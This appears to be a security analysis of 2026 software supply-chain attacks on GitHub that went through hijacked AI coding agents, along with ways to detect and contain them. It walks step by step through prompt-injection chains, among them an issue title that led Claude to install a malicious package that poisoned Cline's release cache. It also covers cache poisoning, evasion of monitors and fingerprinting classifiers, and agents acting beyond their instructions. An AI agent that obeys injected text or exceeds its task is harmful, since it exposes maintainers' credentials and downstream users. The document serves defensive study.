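A weak credential can also lead to a stronger one. RyotaK, for example, showed how to get from an issue-writing token to the Claude App's installation token. A maintainer who looked only at the first agent's permissions would have thought it could do little more than label issues.

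Short expiry times help mainly against a thief who finds a token later, for example in an old log. They help less against code already on the runner, which can use the token immediately without sending it anywhere. That code can also keep a GITHUB_TOKEN valid until the job's time limit by preventing the job from finishing.

Changes an attacker makes with a stolen token remain after the token expires. For example, an attacker with a one-hour token for a cloud role that can create accounts could add one with a permanent key.

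## How stolen access becomes changed code and poisoned releases

An attacker can use a token that expires after an hour to change software that people will keep installing for months. If the calendar library releases a version containing a credential stealer, the stealer can run on the machine of every developer who installs that version and on the runners of every project that depends on it.

Attackers usually get from access to altered software by one of five routes.

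| Route | What the attacker needs | What stands in the way | Who receives the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct push | A token that can write code | Branch protection, which can require a review and passing tests | Anyone who installs the next release |
| Pull request approved by a misled reviewer | A GitHub account | The reviewer's judgment | Anyone who installs the next release |
| Edited workflow | A token that can write workflows | Branch protection, and any rule that a person must approve the use of secrets | At first only the project, which loses its secrets, and then its users if those include a publishing credential |
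| Poisoned build cache | Code running in a workflow that shares a cache with the release workflow | Often nothing, unless the release workflow avoids the cache | Anyone who installs a release built from the cache |
| Stolen publishing credential | The credential | The package index, which checks only that the credential is valid | Anyone who installs the new version, including through automatic updates |

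The number of people at risk depends more on which project is attacked than on the route the attacker takes. On 14 July 2026, an attacker used a GitHub commit to put malicious code into four npm packages from the AsyncAPI project. Together, the packages had over 3 million weekly downloads, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised AsyncAPI npm packages* (2026). The number of people exposed was probably far lower, because a pipeline may download the same package on every run. Datadog Security Labs believes the attacker used a publicly known flaw in the project's pipeline to get the credentials of the bot account that makes its releases.

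An attacker who can mislead an AI reviewer doesn't need to steal anything. In the GitInject test, an instruction file in a pull request kept Claude from reporting a flaw. But the attacker then has to wait for a maintainer to merge and release the change.

An edited workflow can also end up in a release by accident. During the Megalodon campaign in May, an attacker added a malicious workflow to the repository of Tiledesk, a customer-service platform. SecurityWeek quotes SafeDep as saying the attacker "never touched the NPM account". The maintainer published from the altered source without noticing. The Hacker News reports that the malicious code was in a workflow file, which npm doesn't run when someone installs a package, so the danger to Tiledesk's users was probably small.

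### How one workflow can poison another's build

A cache saves a pipeline from downloading the same files on every run. The calendar library's release workflow might store the outside packages it needs under a key calculated from its list of dependencies. On its next run, it looks up the key and uses whatever files it finds there.

On GitHub, workflows that run on the default branch share a cache. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan), explains that any of these workflows can write to the cache under any key, even one whose author never set up caching. A read-only GITHUB_TOKEN doesn't prevent this. An attacker who can run code in a workflow that only labels issues can therefore leave malicious files in the cache for the release workflow to use, a technique known as cache poisoning.

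The attacker can't overwrite an existing cache entry, and deleting one requires a permission that a labelling workflow normally lacks. But GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once a repository's cache exceeds 10 GB. The attacker can fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the real entries, then save malicious ones under the same keys. GitHub used to delete entries only once every 24 hours. Since 20 November 2025 it has deleted them immediately, so an attacker can do all of this within minutes in a single run.

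### From an issue title to Cline's publishing tokens

A month after that change, on 21 December 2025, the developers of the coding agent Cline added a workflow in which Claude sorted and answered new issues. Rizwan (2026) writes in the company's *Post-mortem* that any GitHub user could start Claude by opening an issue, and that Claude had shell access. The workflow used the `allowed_non_write_users` setting that RyotaK later advised against.

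Its permissions looked modest. The token could read the code and write to issues, and the only secret directly exposed was an Anthropic API key. Khan found a path from there to the credentials for publishing Cline itself:

1. An attacker opens an issue whose title imitates a tool's error message and asks Claude to install a helper package.
2. Judging by its address, the package comes from Cline's own repository, but it is really a commit in the attacker's fork.
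3. Claude installs the package. A script in the package runs during installation, before Claude has a chance to inspect it.
4. The script replaces the cached files that Cline's nightly release workflow uses.
5. At about 2:00 UTC, the nightly workflow loads those files, which run the attacker's code and steal the publishing tokens.

Willison (2026) writes that the triage and release workflows used the same cache key. According to Khan, the attacker didn't need a shared key, because code in the triage workflow could have written to any key.

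The nightly workflow held three tokens, one for npm and one for each of two editor extension stores, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. Cline used them to publish test versions, but they could also publish its main releases. This was because the two stores link a token to the publisher, not to a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and regular command-line versions as the same npm package.

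Khan tested the first part of the attack on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude ran his code every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. The workflow used Claude Opus 4.5, the model that best resisted hijacking in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. A low average hijacking rate is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attack tailored to one known workflow.

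### Why the token still worked after Cline replaced its credentials

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reported the flaw to Cline privately, through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | He tried three more times to reach the company |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release workflows failed in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan published his findings, and Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes |
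| 10 February | An anonymous sender told Khan that they had working npm and OpenVSX tokens for Cline, and he passed this on |
| 11 February | Cline replied that it had revoked all its old publishing tokens |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone used the old npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program |
| 17 February, 11:23 to 11:30 a.m. | Cline published a clean version and marked 2.3.0 as one to avoid |

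When Cline replaced its credentials on 9 February, it deleted the wrong npm token. Rizwan says the team then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed none active. The exposed token didn't appear on that page, so the team thought it had finished.

The anonymous sender was therefore right about npm, and Cline had a week to discover this. Rizwan says Cline had properly replaced the OpenVSX token on 9 February, so the sender's claim about that token was probably false or out of date. Cline has since started testing whether the old credential itself still works.

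### What is established about the theft

The Hacker News writes that Khan's attack chain "is exactly what happened" at Cline. That goes further than the evidence.

| Claim | How strong it is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue title could make Claude run code | Established | Khan did it in a copy of the repository, and Cline confirms how it had set up the workflow |
| That code could have reached the publishing tokens | Very likely | Cline accepts the explanation, but Khan reports reproducing only the first stage |
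| Somebody poisoned Cline's cache | Likely | The failed nightly runs show a distinctive fault that Khan's own cache-poisoning tool can leave behind |
| The intruder got in through the triage agent | Inferred | Khan calls it the most obvious path but says the entry point is unclear |
| Someone published version 2.3.0 with a compromised npm token | Established | Cline identified the token and revoked it |
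| The person who stole the token also published the release | Unknown | Nobody has publicly shown who did either |

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. But *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attributes the theft to an account called "glthub-actions", whose name imitates that of GitHub's automation service. It says the account's owner came across Khan's test before Khan published his findings, then used the same flaw. If so, Khan's public disclosure didn't give the attacker the idea, although Cline's failure to act on his private reports gave the attacker more time.

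The hijacked agent is still the best explanation. It was open to every GitHub user for seven weeks, and code running in its workflow could have poisoned the cache that failed. But the cache would look the same if the intruder had run code in another workflow on the default branch.

### What the release installed

The unauthorised release added one instruction, which installed OpenClaw, the agent whose skills registry is ClawHub, on the user's machine. GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records that only the package's settings file differed from the previous version. The release was available for about eight hours. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to The Hacker News, though some may have been automated.

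Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rated the impact low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the release didn't start the background service that OpenClaw needs to act on its own. The attacker's motive is unknown.

The same instruction could have installed anything with the developer's privileges. A version of the Mini Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared a few months later, is an example of what a less restrained attacker might install. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) found that the worm searched more than 1,000 places where developers keep credentials. It also left a program running that checked a stolen token every minute and erased the user's home folder if somebody revoked the token, which is the ordinary response to a theft.

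The editor extension would have been a more damaging target than the command-line program. Khan notes that Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs, and editors can update extensions automatically. Rizwan says Cline checked every version published to both extension stores during the period and found no unauthorised ones.

According to StepSecurity, someone published a malicious version of another extension, Nx Console, in May, when the extension had over 2.2 million installs. The malicious version infected a GitHub employee's machine, and the attacker used that access to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories.

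### TanStack's malicious packages with valid attestations

On 11 May 2026, an attacker used a poisoned cache to compromise TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries for building web applications, without needing to steal an npm token. Linsley's *Postmortem* attributes the compromise to three linked weaknesses: a "pwn request", a cache shared between a fork and the main project, and an OIDC token readable in the runner's memory.

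1. The attacker opened a pull request from a fork. A workflow using the `pull_request_target` trigger ran the proposed code, which could write to the main project's cache.
2. The code put malicious files in the cache.
3. About eight hours later, a maintainer merged an ordinary change. This started the real release workflow, which loaded the files.
4. The attacker's code copied an OIDC token from the runner's memory and exchanged it with npm for permission to publish.
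5. It published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

The last step took six minutes, from 19:20 to 19:26 UTC, according to Appwrite's *The TanStack npm attack shows how fragile modern JavaScript supply chains can be*. One of the compromised packages, a tool for moving between pages of a web application, has more than 12.7 million downloads a week. TanStack's best-known libraries, Query, Table and Form, were not affected. Reinhardt, in *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem*, says an outside researcher spotted the attack within 20 minutes, but the worm could spread by itself. Akamai reports that it soon reached packages linked to Mistral AI, UiPath and OpenSearch.

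The malicious packages also carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed records of which pipeline built a package and from which source. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case on npm. The attestations were accurate, since the packages did come from TanStack's repository and release workflow. But an attestation doesn't show whether the cached files had been tampered with or what else was running on the machine at the time.

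### What an attestation can and can't rule out

An attestation is more useful against someone who steals a publishing token and uses it outside the project's pipeline, as appears to have happened at Cline. The thief can publish a package but can't easily get a signed record tying it to that pipeline. Plate therefore advises users to watch for a missing attestation on a package that normally has one. He also advises maintainers who adopt OIDC publishing to turn off publishing with older tokens, because a thief would otherwise use one of those.

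Since version 2.4.0, Cline has published to npm only through OIDC, with an attestation for every version. Doing so earlier would have made the token stolen from Cline useless, but it would not have stopped the attack Khan described, in which the attacker's code runs inside the release workflow. As in the TanStack attack, that code could have requested an OIDC token and published a release with a valid attestation. Cline also removed the cache from every workflow that handles publishing credentials, which matters more here because it closes the path into the release workflow.

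Checking the source code can also miss malicious code in a release. In October 2026, an attacker added one line to the build settings of litellm, a Python library for calling AI models. StepSecurity's *Top CI/CD Security Incidents* says the attacker made the change only in the build environment. All seven compiled versions of the package contained a credential stealer, while the source on GitHub looked clean. A user could have found the extra files by comparing the package with the source, as Cline did when it checked its own npm releases.

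The TanStack attack required only a workflow that ran a stranger's code and could write to the shared cache, not a hijacked coding agent. But a coding agent can easily be in the same position as that workflow. Suppose the calendar library's AI reviewer runs under `pull_request_target` with a read-only token and decides to run the tests in a stranger's pull request. A maintainer who checked its permissions would see no way for it to change the code or publish a release. But the tests could poison the cache, and the next release would then include whatever the stranger left there.

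An agent that works inside the release workflow, for example to write the release notes, would be a more serious risk. An attacker who hijacked it could target the OIDC token directly, without going through the cache.

### Changes that lasted less than a minute

The largest campaign of this kind in 2026, which Aikido named wfx-loot, began on 10 November. The attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to open test pull requests from thousands of compromised accounts. The attacker learned from these tests which repositories a token could write to, then pushed a script of about 1,500 lines to some of those repositories.

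*Атака вышла за пределы GitHub*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT that draws on Aikido's analysis, reports malicious commits in 8,093 repositories and 4,833 compromised accounts. A second iXBT article, *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), attributes the repository count to SafeDep and gives Aikido's figure of 4,837 accounts. The repository count covers only the default branches of public projects.

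The attacker edited an existing workflow in 7,309 of those repositories, or about nine in ten. In another 771, the attacker set the script to run when an npm package was installed, so it could also run on a developer's own computer. The attacker added a new workflow to only 16 repositories.

A malicious commit doesn't prove that the script ran. Aikido had confirmed about 1,970 runs when Cybernews published *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*, but the true number may be much higher because the attacker deleted the records. According to Help Net Security, the attacker usually undid the change within a minute and then deleted the workflow run and its logs. The current files would look normal to a maintainer who checked them the next morning.

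Branch protection should have blocked some of these pushes, since it can require a commit to pass its tests first. The script got around this by posting false "passed" results. A rule that accepts results from any account with write access adds little protection against a stolen token, because an attacker can use the token to post them.

The attacker made some of the commits under the names of projects' own bots. In 28 repositories belonging to WebdriverIO, a tool for testing websites, the name was wdio-bot. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* reports that the attacker had valid tokens for both developers' and bots' accounts, so the attacker probably used the bot's real access rather than just typing its name. In that case, checking the actor would not have exposed the attacker.

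Undoing a change on GitHub doesn't undo a release that was built from it. Help Net Security reports that automated publishing included the script in version 3.14.3 of neuronai-studio, a PHP package. Aikido advises treating any machine that installed or opened that version as compromised. Automated publishing also included the script in releases of a Go package, but in a workflow file that doesn't run when someone builds the package. At least 50 of the compromised users appear to publish packages, so the attacker could probably have poisoned many more packages. Aikido thinks the attacker was mainly after the pipelines' secrets.

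Some of those secrets could give the attacker access long after the campaign. The script tried to create permanent AWS keys, changed an AWS role so that any AWS account could use it, and added credentials in Microsoft Azure that let the compromised repository's workflows keep signing in. The last two changes survive even if the project replaces every token and key, so its owners have to find and remove them separately.

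Many of the victims may not have recovered from an earlier attack. In October, a campaign called GhostAction added a workflow whose name suggested a security check to repositories that two developers could write to. One of these repositories was an Uber project that its original author could still change, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*. Aikido found that accounts hit by GhostAction were about 1,000 times more likely to appear in the November campaign. In more than 100 repositories, the November attacker put the new script inside GhostAction's workflow file, which nobody had removed. Aikido thinks two different attackers were responsible, because the campaigns used different tools and servers.

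StepSecurity has not established how the November attacker got the tokens, and no published evidence shows that they came from a hijacked coding agent. But some came from the kind of connection that many agents use. GitHub's records show that 173 of the test pull requests, from 19 accounts, went through the GitHub App of the hosting company Fly.io. When developers connect their GitHub accounts to that App, GitHub issues tokens that let the App act for them. StepSecurity found no evidence that anyone had broken into Fly.io. The pull requests listed the developers as their authors, and the App appeared only in a field in GitHub's underlying records. A thief with the equivalent token from a coding agent's App could presumably also act in a developer's name.

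## Detecting an impostor or a hijacked agent

An impostor and a hijacked agent leave different evidence. When someone types an agent's name on a commit or uses its stolen token, no agent session produced the change, so an investigator can check whether the session is missing. A hijacked agent did have a session, and its account, signature and log all match, so only its behaviour can reveal the attack.

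### Matching a commit to a session

The Copilot cloud agent is a useful example because GitHub runs both the agent and the site that records its pushes. The agent's commits have linked to its session logs since March, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), and the agent has signed its commits since April, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026).

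Suppose an unfamiliar Copilot commit appears in a company's repository. An administrator could check it in four steps:

1. Look at the signature. An unsigned commit pushed since April did not come from the Copilot cloud agent. The date of the push matters here, because a forger can backdate the commit itself to a time when Copilot didn't sign.
2. Open the linked session log and check that it describes this change.
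3. Find the matching event in the audit log. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists fields for whether the actor was an agent, which session caused the event and who started it. That person should also be the commit's co-author.
4. Check the credential. GitHub's *Audit log events for your enterprise* lists fields that identify the token behind an event without revealing it. A push with a developer's own token would point to an impostor.

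The calendar library's two maintainers could do only the first two steps, because GitHub reserves this audit log for the owners of enterprise accounts. Even for those owners, the log's Copilot filter covers only the last 180 days, and GitHub's central view of sessions for administrators covers only the last 28. Since July, some enterprises have been able to send prompts, responses and tool calls to their own storage as they happen, according to GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026). The feature also covers Copilot on developers' machines, but only for companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts.

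Session matching works less well for other agents. Claude Code on a developer's machine, for example, commits under the developer's account, so GitHub has no agent session to compare with the commit. Any session record would be on that machine, which the attacker may also control.

A thief who uses a developer's account to give Copilot a task will pass all four checks, since the session is real. GitHub suggests counting agent sessions per user per day, which could expose a thief who starts many but probably not one who starts just one.

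### Recognising an agent by its style

Without session records, an investigator could try to recognise an agent by how it works. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (January 2026), Ghaleb trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from Codex, Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. It used 41 features, including the length of commit messages, the number of files changed and the density of code comments, and its F1 score was 97.2%.

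F1 combines precision and recall. For Claude Code, precision is the share of pull requests labelled "Claude Code" that really came from it, and recall is the share of Claude Code's pull requests that the classifier found. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the result stays low if either rate is low. Claude Code's precision was 82% and its recall 57%, for an F1 of 67%. The overall score is much higher because it weights each agent by its number of pull requests. Codex supplied 65% of them and Claude Code 1.4%. Counting the five agents equally gives about 89%.

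*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, August 2026) tested a new classifier for identifying coding agents after removing the agents' names, links and credit lines from the text. Its weighted F1 was 0.96, but its F1 was 0.84 when all agents counted equally and 0.56 for Claude Code. On a more balanced sample, it scored 0.89 using only titles, descriptions and commit messages, and 0.59 using only code. Adding the code to the other features didn't help.

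Removing the credit lines also exposed a problem with the January study. Its classifier's most important feature was the share of commit messages with more than one line, and crediting an agent adds a line. The classifier therefore relied partly on a label that anyone can add or delete. The January study described Codex's commit messages as detailed, but in August they were consistently brief.

### Whether fingerprinting would survive imitation

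Ghaleb tested how removing an agent's labels affects detection, but did not test whether someone could copy its style. In a version of the August classifier that used only text, removing every label lowered the weighted F1 from 0.97 to 0.95, while Claude Code's score fell from 0.72 to 0.45. A developer can therefore make the use of Claude Code much harder to detect by deleting its credit lines.

An impostor wants the opposite result, which is probably easier to achieve. Copilot's habits are public. It started 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan" and linked the resolved issue in 84%. An attacker could copy both habits, or have the real agent describe a harmless change and then attach that description to malicious code. The classifier would be unlikely to detect the switch because the code contributes almost nothing to the score. Such a classifier is therefore unlikely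 to be reliable against deliberate imitation, though Ghaleb leaves the experiment to future work.

Fingerprinting could still catch careless impostors. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm used one fixed message about updating dependencies for its "claude" commits, while Claude Code's real messages had a median length of 231 characters in Ghaleb's sample. The attacker could remove this difference by hardcoding a longer message. The agents' styles also change over time. When Ghaleb trained the text classifier on the older 70% of pull requests and tested it on the rest, Claude Code's F1 was 0.43, although the sample spanned only about seven months.

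The method is better suited to finding undisclosed AI use when nobody is trying to deceive the classifier. It separated agents' pull requests from people's with an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced sample. At least 5% of the supposedly human pull requests contained explicit signs of an agent's help.

### Checking what a hijacked agent reads

None of these methods detects a hijacked agent, because it still has its own session and style. A defender can instead look for the attack in the text the agent reads.

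GitHub removes hidden text such as HTML comments before passing an issue to Copilot, but publishes no detection rate for this filter. Anthropic describes a broader check in Claude Code's automatic mode, where a probe scans files, web pages and command output. If text looks like an injection, the harness still passes it to the model but adds a warning to the prompt, so the protection depends on the model heeding the warning.

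Instruction files are especially hard to screen. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) reports a test of five injection detectors on harmless and malicious files. One detector, PromptArmor, flagged many harmless files because it looks for instructions to an agent, which every instruction file contains.

Some researchers look at the model's internal activity instead of the text. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026), a probe on the small open model Qwen3-8B detected 97.39% of hijackings at a 5% false-alarm rate. A project that rents a closed model can't use this method itself, because only the vendor can access the model's internal activity.

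Such scores may also overstate the probe's accuracy. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that probes can pass the standard tests by tracking how far a conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. They then raise false alarms on clean sessions at the same stage. The paper recommends testing each probe on clean runs of the same tasks, which could lower the 97.39% figure.

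### Reviewing what it tries to do

A reviewer of proposed actions only has to notice that the agent is about to do something its user didn't ask for, even if the reviewer doesn't recognise the injection. In a simulated GitHub task from *HARDE* (2026), a user asked an agent to upload some files, and an instruction planted in one of them told it to invite a stranger to the repository. A fixed rule might have allowed the invitation because inviting someone is a normal action. The monitor read the whole session, traced the invitation to the file and blocked the invitation. The agent then finished the upload.

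Claude Code's automatic mode also reviews actions, in two stages. mbgsec (2026) reproduces Anthropic's own figures. The fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of real traffic, and adding the slower second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some actions that the first had correctly stopped, which raised the share of missed "overeager" actions, in which Claude went beyond its instructions, from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data thefts.

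People did worse than the classifier in a study Anthropic used to justify making the mode the default. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%.

An outside test found many more false alarms. *Tether* (2026) ran automatic mode, using Claude Sonnet 5, on recorded coding sessions. Automatic mode flagged 86.9% of the bad sessions but also 35.3% of the good ones, mostly by blocking file edits that the task had explicitly allowed. Giving it the written policy cut false alarms to 14.7% and detection to 82.4%.

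The 0.4% and 35.3% false-alarm rates may conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic's figure seems to be per action, while *Tether* counts whole sessions. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a session of 100 actions would have a 33% chance of at least one. The tests also used different tasks and models.

### Watching processes and network traffic

A reviewer can learn very little from a command that runs a script, because the harmful steps may be inside the script. A monitor on the runner can track system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a server. In Microsoft's test, such a monitor could have detected Claude's file-reading tool opening the runner's environment variables, provided it covered the harness as well as the shell.

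*Tether* enforces a written policy on these calls. On the same recorded sessions, it detected all 199 bad ones and wrongly flagged five of the 218 good ones (2.3%). The comparison favours *Tether* because its developers ran the test and counted only attacks within its scope. Its false alarms include an agent that happens to open a file of secrets while searching a folder. The monitor can't distinguish this from theft by the system call alone.

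*AgentSpy* (2026) applied fixed rules to system calls to detect attacks delivered through skills. All the attacks it missed were backdoors that the agent wrote, without using the network, into files it was allowed to edit. A system-call monitor is much better at detecting a stolen key than a harmful line of code. Missing these backdoors is a serious gap for a coding agent, whose normal job is to edit those files.

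Network monitors have a similar limit. The destination alone would not have exposed Guan's attacks, which sent credentials out through GitHub. Live monitoring is feasible, however. *ShieldNet* (2026) describes a monitor that ran beside Claude Code and gave a new verdict after every 50 packets while the agent used malicious MCP servers.

An attacker may also target the monitor. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists a compromised observer and plausible forged records among the causes of missed attacks. A monitor that shares a runner with the attacker's code needs protection from that code and should send its records off the runner as it creates them.

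### Alerts on workflows, instruction files and hooks

A simpler method is to alert a person whenever someone changes a file that can start or steer an agent. GitHub recommends this for agents' changes to workflows, instruction files and MCP settings. Projects should also set alerts for the settings files that contain hooks, which the 2026 worms used. The push itself has to trigger the alert, because an attacker may undo the change within a minute.

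GitHub's suggested rule matches events where the actor is an agent. On its own, that rule would have missed the push to SAP's repository, which GitHub recorded under a developer's account. A safer alert covers every actor. The audit log also doesn't list the changed files, so GitHub advises combining the log with the separate notifications it sends about each push.

| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms | Source of the figures |
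|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden text | No rate published | No rate published | GitHub describes the filter |
| Probe inside Qwen3-8B | 97.39% | 5%, set in advance | Research test |
| Automatic mode, both stages | 83% of overeager actions, 94.3% of artificial thefts | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| Automatic mode on recorded sessions | 86.9% | 35.3% | *Tether* |
| System-call policy on the same sessions | 100% | 2.3% | *Tether*, testing its own tool |
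| Alerts on sensitive files | No rate published | No rate published | GitHub recommends them |

These rates come from different tests, so only the two *Tether* rows can be compared directly. None of them shows how a method would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose attackers hijack 10 of the 10,000 agent sessions a company runs each month. The company's detector matches the Qwen3-8B probe, catching 97.39% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones.

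| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked sessions | 9.7 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Clean sessions | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |

The company gets about 509 alerts, of which about 10 are real. In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that attackers hijack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

which here is 1.9%. At a hijacking rate of 1%, it would be 16%. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation* uses that rate in its cost estimates and says it is higher than estimates for web pages. To make half the alerts real at the 0.1% rate, the company would need to cut false alarms to about 0.1%.

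F1 can hide this problem because it depends on how common attacks are in the test. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) makes this point about AI reviewers and notes that F1 ignores the good cases a reviewer correctly accepts. The company's detector would have an F1 of 0.96 if the test had equal numbers of hijacked and clean sessions, but its F1 is 0.04 in the example above.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) instead counts alerts per 1,000 sessions (51 in the example), which lets a company estimate how much work to expect. The study scores sessions after they finish, so a correct alert may come after the token has been stolen. Blocking actions as they happen avoids this delay, but each false alarm then interrupts someone's work.

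The company could run a second, slower check on flagged sessions, as Anthropic does with actions, and accept that this check will clear some real attacks. It could also prioritize signals that legitimate work rarely produces. For example, a new Copilot commit without a matching session is more suspicious than a session that only contains instruction-like text.

### Finding risky workflows before an attack

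Maintainers can also check in advance for workflows that would let a stranger influence an agent. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, call this weakness agentic workflow injection (AWI). Their tool, TaintAWI, reads workflow files without running them and traces untrusted text from one step to the next.

One example came from OpenAI's own Codex repository, where a workflow asked Codex to choose labels for new issues. TaintAWI's analysis runs as follows:

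1. It marks the issue's title and body as untrusted, because a stranger can write them.
2. It follows them into Codex's prompt. Codex has tools, so the stranger's text could steer what it does. The researchers call this "prompt-to-agent".
3. It marks Codex's answer as untrusted too, and follows it into a script that changes the issue's labels. This second path, "prompt-to-script", can exist even when the model has no tools of its own.
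4. It checks whether anything stops a stranger from starting the workflow. Here, a setting allowed everyone.

The researchers ran TaintAWI on 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories in just over 12 minutes. It flagged 519. They reviewed each by hand and judged that 496 were exploitable and 23 were false alarms, a precision of 95.6%. Of the exploitable workflows, 343 were previously unknown. Without the check for access rules, the tool would have flagged 881.

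"Exploitable" here means that the path is open, not that an attack succeeded against a live model. The researchers formally reported 85 cases and received 26 responses from maintainers. When the paper appeared, maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases. OpenAI acknowledged the one case in its repository.

Most of the 496 cases did not involve a coding agent. The largest group used GitHub's ai-inference action, which returns a model's text for later steps to use. The shares below are calculated from the paper's counts.

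| Action | Workflows examined | Judged exploitable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49% |
| Gemini CLI | 244 | 31 | 13% |
| Claude Code base action | 227 | 20 | 9% |
| Codex | 492 | 14 | 3% |
| Claude Code Action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |

Of these five, only the Codex and Claude Code Actions have their own settings for who may start them, and they have the lowest shares. Projects may use the other actions more often for public issues, which could explain part of the difference. Still, only 56 of the 881 workflows with a risky path had an effective access check written by the project, so the action's defaults matter a lot.

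TaintAWI also misses some cases. Wang and colleagues checked 400 alerts that only other scanners had raised and found 13 real problems. The tool assumes that an action's access check works, so it would not have found the flaw that let any GitHub App pass as a trusted bot. It lists fields such as titles and comments as untrusted sources, but not files in a pull request, so it would probably miss a malicious CLAUDE.md.

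The researchers' advice to maintainers could create another blind spot. They suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. TaintAWI would presumably stop flagging the workflow, because the stranger's text would no longer be in the initial prompt. But the agent would still read that text when it fetched the issue, as Claude did in RyotaK's attack.

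## Containing a hijacked agent

An agent that reads issues written by strangers will sometimes follow malicious instructions in one, even if its maintainers screen them well. Containment limits what the agent can do when that happens. The calendar library's maintainers could tolerate a hijacked agent that mislabels an issue, but not one that publishes a release.

Each of the usual barriers stops some attacks and leaves others open.

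| Barrier | An attack it stops | An attack it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A command that reads a developer's saved cloud keys | Theft through a tool that runs outside the sandbox |
| Network allowlist | Sending a stolen key to the attacker's own server | Posting the key in a comment on GitHub |
| Narrow, short-lived token | Reading or changing the owner's other repositories | Misuse of whatever the token allows while the agent runs |
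| No saved checkout credential | Reading the GITHUB_TOKEN from the downloaded project's settings | Theft of the model provider's key |
| Restricted tools | A shell command that copies a key | A review that leaves out a flaw |
| Trusted copies of instruction files | A pull request that supplies its own CLAUDE.md | A malicious file that somebody has already merged |
| Protected branches | A direct push to the branch that releases come from | A malicious change that a misled reviewer approves |
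| Separate publishing rights | Publishing a package with a key from the agent's runner | A poisoned cache that the release workflow loads |

### Sandboxes, network limits and tokens

Sandboxes and network limits stopped three simple attempts at theft that Isbarov and colleagues tried early in GitInject. The sandbox hid the GITHUB_TOKEN from the commands the agent ran, and network rules blocked connections to outside hosts. The researchers then got around these limits by having the agent read the copy of the token that GitHub's download step had saved on disk and post it in a comment.

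A sandbox has to cover every tool and file through which the agent could reach a credential. Researchers got the project's API key through Claude's file-reading tool, which ran outside the sandbox that confined its shell. Microsoft (2026) advises defenders to treat a workflow as high-risk if it processes untrusted GitHub content and also has secrets, file-reading tools or a way to communicate externally.

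A network allowlist, which names the sites an agent may contact, nearly always has to include GitHub, and Guan's attacks sent stolen credentials out through GitHub. Limiting what the agent can do on GitHub is therefore more useful than limiting which sites it can contact.

What a hijacked agent can do depends mainly on its token. Haulos describes a careful setup in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, with a short-lived, narrowly scoped GitHub App token and a local sandbox around the agent, but still advises most developers against giving an agent direct access. A narrow token reduces the number of repositories an attacker can damage, but within those repositories a hijacked agent keeps the rights its normal task requires. An agent that fixes bugs, for example, needs permission to write code.

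A project can keep code from a hijacked agent out of a release. Branch protection can require a person's review before a merge, and maintainers can give publishing rights only to a workflow that runs no agent. The release workflow also needs to build without a shared cache, as Cline's now does, or code on the agent's runner could affect the release build.

### Keeping an attacker's instruction files out

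Loading an instruction file from the base branch is safest because the agent then reads the guidance the maintainers have already accepted. A pull request can propose a new CLAUDE.md without that file governing the review of that pull request.

Isbarov and colleagues tested the blunter method of removing every Markdown file from the downloaded project before the agent starts. This also removes legitimate documentation that the agent may need to review. Another option is to skip the workflow when a pull request changes only instruction files, but an attacker can get around that by adding an ordinary code change.

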